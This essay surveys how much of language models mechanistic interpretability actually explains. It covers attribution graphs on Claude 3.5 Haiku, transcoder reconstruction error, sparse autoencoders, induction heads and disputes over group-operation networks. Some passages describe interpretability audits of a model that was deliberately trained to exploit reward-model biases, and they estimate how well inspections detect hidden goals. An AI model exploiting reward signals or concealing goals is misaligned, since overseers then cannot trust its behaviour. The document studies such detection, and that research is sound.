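A complete account of how GPT-2 Small chooses between "Mary" and "John" would still explain only one small part of what the model does. Critics and defenders both quote percentages to show how much of a network researchers understand, but these percentages often measure different things. It helps to separate four kinds of coverage:

- Unit coverage is the share of a network's neurons or features that have an adequate label. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, fewer than 1% of neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and many of those labels failed closer tests.
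- Input coverage is the share of prompts on which a method gives an intelligible account of how the model reached its output.
- Variance coverage is the share of the variation in a network's activations that an explanation reproduces.
- Performance coverage is the share of the model's performance that remains when the explanation takes the place of the part it explains. The IOI circuit's 87% is a figure of this kind, for one task.

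A method can do well on one measure of coverage and badly on another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs in an 18-layer language model. Each feature in the transcoder can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The largest version had 10 million features and reproduced roughly 88% of the variation in the MLPs' output (a reconstruction error of about 11.5%). But when the researchers ran the model with the transcoder in place of all the MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts.

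Small errors accumulate because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. If the error in each of the transcoder's 17 layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the final answer, the chance that none of them changed it would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. The test was also harder than ordinary text, because the researchers used only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On easy words, such as the "of" in "United States of America", the two models would probably agree more often.

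### A quarter of the prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features and used it to draw attribution graphs for a series of case studies.

In one published example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, then to features that promote the word "Austin". To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

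In another case study, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues call these examples success cases and a biased sample, and estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Casper had complained that researchers rarely tell readers how many other cases they examined, so even a rough success rate is an improvement.

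The researchers say this figure is difficult to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what is satisfying. It also describes prompts they chose, which may differ from what people type into Claude. If they mostly tried prompts that seemed to suit the method, the success rate on ordinary prompts would be lower. Lindsey and colleagues also write that even their best case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a success isn't a full explanation.

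In the rhyming study, the team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The version of the model behind each graph gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers build it to do so. For each prompt, they add back the difference between the MLPs' real output and the transcoder's reconstruction as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the features explain that output.

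For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, nearly twice the figure for the 18-layer model. On some prompts, the error nodes hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues asked for password-stealing software in a message full of misspellings and random capitals, the model refused, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognized the request.

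Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, its graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older work on induction heads explained this better. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly leaves out the step in which the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

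The team concentrated on cases where attention wasn't central to the behaviour, which is one source of bias in its sample. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs. The one-in-four estimate predates this method.

The graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a familiar person, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but an ordinary graph omits them.

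Researchers then prune the graphs to make them readable. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or deleted nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 when the graph was pruned to 236 nodes and 0.70 when it was pruned to 55, the default setting.

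The remaining features may also interact differently in the real model. When the team perturbed both the original model and the version behind the graph, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew significantly over later layers. In the case studies, interventions usually had the predicted effect. However, the researchers typically changed several features at once, tried the intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group of features has any influence, but it is more likely to succeed than a test of one feature at one layer.

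### A replication on a task with a known answer

Outsiders can't rerun the studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire instead tried circuit tracing on the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. Hanna and colleagues had already found MLP neurons in that model that work together to promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, so Goodfire could compare its results with theirs.

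Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and reports 59% token accuracy, which it describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. It drew a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year and measured which answers each feature promoted.

The features only partly matched the earlier account. Several influential ones promoted later years, as expected. But one strongly favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, the reverse of what the task requires.

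Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original study. This is good support for using the method to explore a model. The evidence that it recovers the right mechanism is weaker, because Goodfire hand-picked the features it describes and found them all from one prompt. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. The mismatch may not come from the transcoder, since the earlier circuit was an imperfect standard that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

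### What reconstruction error can hide

An SAE also leaves part of a network's activations unexplained, and that part can be small but important. Suppose a layer's activation vector on one token has a length of 10, and a component of length 1, perpendicular to the rest, marks the text as untrustworthy. The squared lengths of perpendicular components add up, so this one accounts for 1²/10², or 1%, of the total. An SAE could miss it completely and still reproduce the other 99%.

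The L1 penalty makes an SAE especially likely to lose faint features. Suppose a feature's true strength is *x*, the SAE gives it strength *f*, and the penalty is *λ* for each unit of strength. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, it adds

(*x* − *f*)² + *λf*

to the SAE's loss. This is smallest when *f* = *x* − *λ*/2. If *x* is less than *λ*/2, the best available choice is *f* = 0, which switches the feature off.

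The error therefore tends to contain whatever is faint, rather than just random noise. It also contains whatever the dictionary has no room for, which Ameisen and colleagues give as one reason for their own error nodes. In the example of the garbled request for password-stealing software, the information that led the model to refuse was presumably in the error.

A fairly good reconstruction can still use the wrong features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial activations. A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but it can also make labels less general and make it harder to label features adequately. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Each of these features tended to be active on fewer of the prompts in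 larger transcoders.

### Ten percent of the variance

A small share of the variance can also have a large effect. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) assigns each token in a model's vocabulary a direction in the activations. The researchers found these directions by calculating how small changes in a layer affect the model's present and later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space part of a model's activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance.

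The team tested the J-space's importance on 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country. They used another method to build a representation of each step, then split it into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with the corresponding part for another country, for example, the answer changed to match in 61% of trials. Replacing the remainder in the same way changed the answer to match in 28%.

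Experiments of this kind also show how often a method fails, which a display of successful examples does not. In another test, the researchers used 50 factual prompts and drew each substitute concept at random from the same category as the original. For a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test, the researchers applied the same swap to several kinds of question. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. The failures occurred mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as with number words.

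These are success rates on tasks the researchers designed, so they don't measure how much of Claude's ordinary behaviour the J-space explains. For some behaviour it explains very little. The team swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

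The paper also reports evidence of rhyme planning. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light". Because it comes from a different technique, this result makes the earlier finding more credible, though both studies come from Anthropic.

### How much performance an explanation should recover

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and other sceptics objected that existing work explained little of models' performance. One participant guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of induction heads. But the sceptics also estimated that replacing the heads with code that does strict induction would recover 10–20% of the performance lost by ablating them. The numbers differ so much because the first was a guess at how much of "what's going on" the hypothesis explains,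 which is much harder to define than lost performance.

Neel Nanda offered a better example, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of words the model would otherwise wrongly repeat. On ordinary text, this description accounted for 77% of the head's effect on performance, while a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. The sceptics replied that 30–40% wasn't a complete explanation and that large models might require about 99%.

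The sceptics reasoned that a simple model already achieves most of an advanced model's improvement in loss. Suppose a model with its important parts ablated has a loss of 7, a small working model has a loss of 3.2, and a large one has a loss of 2. The small model achieves (7 − 3.2)/(7 − 2), or 76%, of the large model's improvement. An explanation that recovers 76% of the large model's performance might therefore cover only what the small model can do and miss every ability that makes the large one dangerous. The sceptics estimated, without checking the numbers, that recovering anything less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

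Nanda found this compelling, but argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between those models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. This suggests measuring performance on those cases instead of averaging over all text. He also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from the ablations, which put a model in unusual states. A sceptic answered that the explanation might be wrong in an important way. We can't tell which of them is right from recovered performance alone.

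Nanda replied more broadly that explaining one important part of a model can be useful, and that induction heads show that models contain structure people can understand. The sceptics agreed that there is more structure than in a random model, but doubted that "French neuron" is a good description of a neuron that fires on French text. There may be many such neurons, each with a more specific job that the label leaves out.

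### Claims that need coverage

One prompt can be enough to show that a mechanism exists in a model. If Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, that is true of the model even if the method used to find it fails on every other prompt. The claim requires good evidence from interventions on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs of this kind.

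But they also write that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate steps, which is a claim about frequency. Neither one successful prompt about Dallas nor a handful of chosen examples can support it. Later tests on 50 factual prompts give it some support, at least for newer Claude models and questions of that type. Similarly, "Claude plans its rhymes" should be qualified, because the team found planned words in only about half of the poems.

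Lindsey and colleagues did sample conversations to support one of their broader claims. They studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same messages, the feature was active in only one. This is good evidence that the format activates the feature, at least for short messages.

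An assurance that a model is safe needs far more coverage, because the dangerous mechanism may be in the part nobody has explained. Lindsey and colleagues say that their methods would very likely miss important safety-relevant computations, so finding no problem should reduce suspicion only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an inspection would detect such a goal 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is

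(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With a detection rate of 99%, it would fall to about 0.1%. The one-in-four success rate for attribution graphs can't be used as the detection rate, because a hidden goal might be much harder to find in a model than the way it recalls the capital of Texas.

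## Whether case studies add up to theory: the stamp-collecting charge

The worry behind the stamp-collecting charge is that even if researchers could explain everything Claude 3.5 Haiku does, they might have to start again with the next model.

Critics of interpretability rarely, if ever, use Rutherford's phrase. *Interpretability through two lenses biology and physics*, a LessWrong post, comes closest. It criticizes researchers for continually attaching auxiliary networks to language models, which produce millions of features and a vast number of possible circuits, instead of looking for a simpler mathematical description. The post likens this to biologists continually adding species to the taxonomy of insects.

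### Findings that did not last

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability findings have often caused excitement but none has held up over time. Their examples include feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, and SAEs. They also describe a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

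Hendrycks and Hiscott think this record is to be expected from a complex system. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and a model with terabytes of weights probably can't be described accurately in a paragraph. A short description would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has helped to develop.

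Part of the trouble may be that interpretability researchers have no benchmark score for whether a network's internals make sense. Someone who designs a worse image classifier finds out from its score, but a bad interpretability method can attract years of work before someone debunks it, and the field may then be about where it started.

However, a list of failures can be as selective as a list of successes. This one leaves out curve detectors, modular addition and induction heads, which have held up much better. The compression argument is also a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to explaining one of its abilities.

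The cognitive scientist Sean Trott raises a more precise problem in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small language model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If someone retrained the model from a different random seed, we would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The finding might be correct, yet we would learn nothing from it about the retrained model. The same is true of the IOI circuit if we treat it as a list of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small.

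To say something general, the researcher has to say what should carry over. Trott suggests five possibilities:

- Function: other models have heads that do the same job.
- Development: the heads form at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relations: they connect to the same kinds of component.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

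Unlike a list of heads, each of these claims could turn out to be false in the next model.

### Spectral lines before Bohr

Defenders reply that description has to come first. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah and Jermyn give the example of spectral lines, the particular colours of light that each chemical element emits. They describe the discovery of these lines as a qualitative result that became quantitative only when Niels Bohr saw what it implied about electrons.

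This history leaves out a useful step. In 1885, 28 years before Bohr published his model of the atom, Johann Balmer found a formula that fitted the wavelengths of four of hydrogen's lines:

wavelength = 364.5 nm × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

The four lines correspond to *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Setting *n* to 7 gives 397 nm, and Balmer then learned that someone had already measured a line there. He didn't know why the formula worked, but he could use the known lines to predict others. Case studies could pass a similar test long before anyone has a full theory, if researchers can use findings in some networks to predict what they will see in others.

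In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), machine learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran doubts that deep learning will ever be interpretable in a strong sense. But he says that interpretability results turn into a theory as they become more general and precise.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say they think a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. It makes quantitative predictions about training, mostly about coarse averages rather than individual components. In their analogy, mechanistic interpretability is the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics is its physics, and each should help the other. This gives case studies a role but concedes part of the stamp-collecting charge, since most of the general laws would come from people who don't do case studies. But biology has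 general theories too, so the analogy doesn't settle whether interpretability can produce any.

### From the cat-and-car neuron to sparse autoencoders

Work on superposition is one of the best candidates for a series of case studies that led to a theory. It began with the puzzle of polysemantic neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars. In the next layer, the network spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Since a picture of a car seldom contains a dog, later layers can usually distinguish the two.

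The hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few features are present at once. Suppose a network has to remember whether each of two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is present (1) or absent (0), but has only one internal number, *h*, to do it with. It could set

*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and read a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This fails only when both are present, because *h* is then 0 and the network misses both. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2*p*². If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second whenever it appears, and the average error is *p*. With *p* at 5%, sharing costs 0.005 and storing one feature costs 0.05. With *p* at 60%, sharing costs 0.72 and storing one feature costs 0.60,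 so sharing is no longer worth it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea on small networks that had to reproduce features the researchers had chosen. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranging the features' directions in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. This confirmed that superposition can happen and that rarity encourages it.

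It didn't show that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models. A network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately can have them too. If one neuron's activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and another's is *x*₁ − *x*₂, both respond to both features, although there are as many neurons as features. The prediction specific to superposition is that a layer contains more meaningful directions than neurons, and SAEs gave researchers a way to look for those directions.

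The results are mixed. Gorton's missing curve features, which no single neuron represents, are what the hypothesis predicts. But SAEs also find easily labeled features in random networks, and they missed most of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that DeepMind's SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

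*Case Studies*, an online collection that grades published claims about mechanisms, rates the two parts of this history separately. It treats superposition as validated in toy models but not yet confirmed in real ones. It gives SAE features its lowest grade, "proposed", because they may be properties of the SAE's dictionary rather than of the model.

The cat-and-car neuron led to a general hypothesis, a mathematical model and a new method, so studying it produced more than a collection of examples. The toy models also show when superposition should occur, which is when features are rare. But when the new method, SAEs, fails, that isn't clear evidence against the hypothesis, because a network might use superposition in a way that SAEs are bad at untangling. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute in the large models where it matters most.

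### Induction heads in larger models

Induction heads are a better test because researchers knew what to look for in the next model. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021 in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. When the model reaches the second A in the sequence ABA, a head in the second layer attends to B, which is marked as following A, and predicts that B will come next. Because the second head depends on the first head's output, an ordinary one-layer model shouldn't be able to do this.

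Olsson and colleagues then looked for induction heads in models with up to about 13 billion parameters. They also made the much larger claim that these heads might be the main source of in-context learning in transformers of any size, and gave six arguments for it:

1. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models showed neither change.
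2. When the researchers altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier, and it appeared even in one-layer models.
3. Ablating induction heads in small models reduced in-context learning.
4. Some heads in larger models that copied exact sequences also did more abstract matching, for instance between a sentence and its translation.
5. The known mechanism could plausibly extend from exact matches to approximate ones.
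6. Small and large models looked alike on many of these measurements, so the same explanation might hold for both.

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence from interventions on small models without MLPs, but mostly correlations for large models. The timing is suggestive, though anything else that developed in the same period would fit it equally well. The sixth argument extends the conclusion to large models, but it relies on the assumption that an explanation of a small model carries over to a large one, which is much of what the stamp-collecting charge disputes.

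Later work supports the mechanism more than the larger claim. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison with function-vector heads counts against that claim. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. The models relied mostly on these heads to translate words, but needed the original kind to copy nonsense. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia models of several sizes use the same mechanism to copy both common and rare words.

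Induction heads have therefore turned up reliably from model to model, and *Case Studies* calls them the gold standard for mechanisms in real models. Their importance has not carried over nearly as well, at least when in-context learning means learning a task from examples. A reader of only the two-layer study could have correctly predicted that larger models would contain induction heads, but would have been wrong to conclude that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn a new task.

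### Adding on a clock

Two careful teams studied the same small networks, trained on group operations, of which modular addition is the simplest, and disagreed about what the networks do. Such disagreement makes the stamp-collecting charge hard to answer.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the total returns to 0 after 112. They found that it treats each number as an angle, as on a 12-hour clock. At nine o'clock the hour hand is at 270°. Five more hours turn it 150° to 420°, which is 60° past a full circle, or two o'clock.

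If *w* is the angle of one step, the network stores the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb* and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. With steps of 30°, however, an answer that is off by one hour still scores 0.87. The network therefore adds up the scores from several step sizes. If the clock also uses steps of 150°, the correct answer scores 1 + 1 = 2, while the answer that is off by one scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The best wrong answer now scores 1.

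In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that even in this case, small changes to a network's settings could make it learn a different algorithm for the same sums, and that some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five items form another group, but the order in which shuffles are combined matters, unlike in addition. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and output the single shuffle *ab* that has the same effect as doing both.

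Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the clock algorithm to explain these networks. Their account uses representations, which assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network, they argued,

1. looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*,
2. multiplies them to get the matrix for *ab*, and
3. scores each answer *c* by multiplying this by the matrix that undoes *c* and adding up the diagonal of the result.

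For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle *θ* has cos *θ* twice on its diagonal, so the score is twice the clock score. For shuffles, one simple choice is a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 marking the slot each item moves to. Its diagonal sums to the number of items that end up where they started. Undoing *c* puts all five items back if *c* is right, and at most three if it is wrong.

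In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argued that each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular set of shuffles called a coset, such as the 24 that put item 1 in slot 5.

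A neuron can do this with simple addition. If slots 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the first shuffle adds the value of the slot where it puts item 1. The second shuffle subtracts the value of the slot whose item it moves to slot 5. When the two slots are the same, the values cancel and item 1 ends up in slot 5.

Suppose the first shuffle puts item 1 in slot 2, which contributes 2. If the second shuffle moves the contents of slot 2 to slot 5, it contributes −2, and the total is 0. If it moves the contents of slot 4 to slot 5 instead, it contributes 2. The total is then 4, so the neuron fires, and the network can rule out every answer that puts item 1 in slot 5. A neuron can't output a negative number, so a second neuron with the signs reversed handles totals below zero. There are 25 combinations of item and slot, which together identify any shuffle.

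Much of the evidence fit both accounts equally well. Suppose the network scores an answer *c* by counting the cosets of this kind that *c* shares with *ab*. This score is the number of items that the two shuffles put in the same slot, which equals the number of items back in place after doing *ab* and undoing *c*. The matrix account gives the same score, so two quite different algorithms would produce the same output on every question.

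Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on five items and 100 trained on six. More than 99% of neurons showed some tendency to take the same value throughout a coset, and most did so almost perfectly. The team also altered the networks to test their explanation. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should stop the right totals from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%. Reversing both signs should not reduce accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Letting each neuron respond to negative as well as positive totals should make it a cleaner detector, and the networks' loss fell.

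### The reconciliation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had not fully explained how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account was consistent with many different sets of weights, including some that wouldn't solve the task.

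Wu and colleagues noticed that the networks use small sets of vectors, and that each matrix only rearranges the vectors within a set. For shuffles of five items, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set, so a complete circuit of this kind needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The neurons' input weights come from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. These weights are also the same for every shuffle that sends a given vector to the same place, which explains the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any input weights with both properties must have this structure.

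Their account also explained why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled the first team. The smallest set of vectors for the common one has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the rarer one has ten members and needs 100. More generally, the smaller a representation's smallest set, the more often networks learn it. This explains results that already existed, but someone could use it to make a prediction about a new group.

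To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the idealized network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, and the difference can reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

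Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. Programs based on their own account took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For about half, the programs guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the account, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. Programs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, but this is limited evidence against that account because a better program based on it might have produced a guarantee.

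Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't explain, and the results were broadly similar. Stander's results therefore gave the coset account only modest support, although the interventions could have refuted it.

### Whether the dispute was a failure

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this dispute as a warning. The first two papers both passed peer review and looked credible, and only a third study showed that each was partly right. Lan and colleagues consider such ambiguity unacceptable for anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system in medicine or finance.

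Still, the episode is a fairly good example of how knowledge should accumulate. The three papers appeared within 20 months, used the same task and network design, and built on one another. Chughtai discussed the work with Stander's team, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him. The main observations of both earlier teams held up, and their mistakes were in the algorithms they inferred.

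Theorists have also begun to explain why networks learn these solutions. According to Wu and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues proved that a closely related kind of network must match Chughtai's observations if it separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin. Case studies found the pattern first, and theorists then derived it from a general principle, much as Bohr derived Balmer's formula from his model of the atom.

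The dispute is more worrying for what it suggests about larger models. The networks had a single hidden layer, the researchers could try every possible input, and mathematicians had understood the task for more than a century. Even so, after three attempts, researchers still had no good explanation for about half the networks. A case study of a commercial language model has none of these advantages, and outsiders often can't repeat it. If its explanation is wrong in the way these were, the mistake could easily go uncorrected for much longer.

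### What recurs from one model to another

*Zoom In* speculates that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but acknowledges that it has only a few examples. If the speculation is true, a good description of one network should partly apply to others.

Individual neurons give little support to the idea that case-study findings carry over from one model to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Over 100 million tokens of text, just 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. A label for a randomly chosen neuron would therefore usually apply to only one network. But the neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret and fell into a few families. Selection rarely helps a study generalize, but it may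 do so here, because researchers who pick clear neurons to write about may be picking ones that are unusually likely to recur.

The group networks show that a general account can coexist with a lot of variation. Chughtai and colleagues thought every network used circuits from one family, but a network could learn any subset of them. Researchers could use this account to predict what kinds of circuit the next network would contain, but not which ones.

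Trott measured recurrence for one of the simplest mechanisms in a language model, the 1-back head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine versions of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For a head *h* and a text of *n* tokens, the score is

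*R*ₕ = [*A*ₕ(2, 1) + *A*ₕ(3, 2) + … + *A*ₕ(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token *j* when processing token *i*. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

The strongest 1-back heads emerged at about the same time in all 36 models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. In larger models, these heads emerged earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. The position of the strongest heads varied much more, especially between models of different sizes.

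The 95% is less impressive than it looks. Scores are low in every model before the heads emerge and high afterwards, so any curve that rises at about the right time will fit well. The models also shared an architecture and training data, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not the effect of removing them. The effect of size is more interesting because it suggests a rule that someone could test on a larger Pythia model.

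Trott cites other evidence on more complicated mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues found that several circuits develop along similar lines in Pythia models of different sizes, and Zhang and colleagues found similar circuits in models trained on different languages. Several studies suggest that specialized circuits start to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. These regularities are modest, but they are claims about models in general and could prove false in the next model studied.

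It is still hard to say how often a case study's findings carry over to other models. Trott chose 1-back heads because he was fairly confident he would find them everywhere, and induction heads are famous partly because they appear so reliably. Mechanisms that exist in only one model are much less likely to get a follow-up study, so the published record probably makes recurrence look more common than it is. To correct for this, someone could draw 30 published circuits at random, write down what each should look like in a model nobody has examined, and report how many of them appear there.

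## Preregistration, blind prediction and independent audit

If a researcher preregisters her predictions of what 30 circuits will look like in an unexamined model, other people can check that she didn't change them to fit the results. She also commits herself in advance to what she will measure, which data she will exclude and which analysis will decide the question. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, after realizing how easily they could get a significant result by trying one analysis after another and reporting the one that worked. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Almost all the originals had found a significant effect, but only about 36% of the repeats did. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites the case of Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell,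 known for claiming, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often reanalysed its data until an effect appeared, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

### When the data already exist

Preregistration protects a study only if the researcher can't see the data before registering. A psychologist has to recruit volunteers to get data, but anyone can download GPT-2 Small, try 50 versions of an ablation in a morning and then preregister the one that worked.

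Researchers can reduce this problem by disclosing what they have already seen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, has a public registration with a statement of foreknowledge. In that statement, the researchers disclose that they already knew one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

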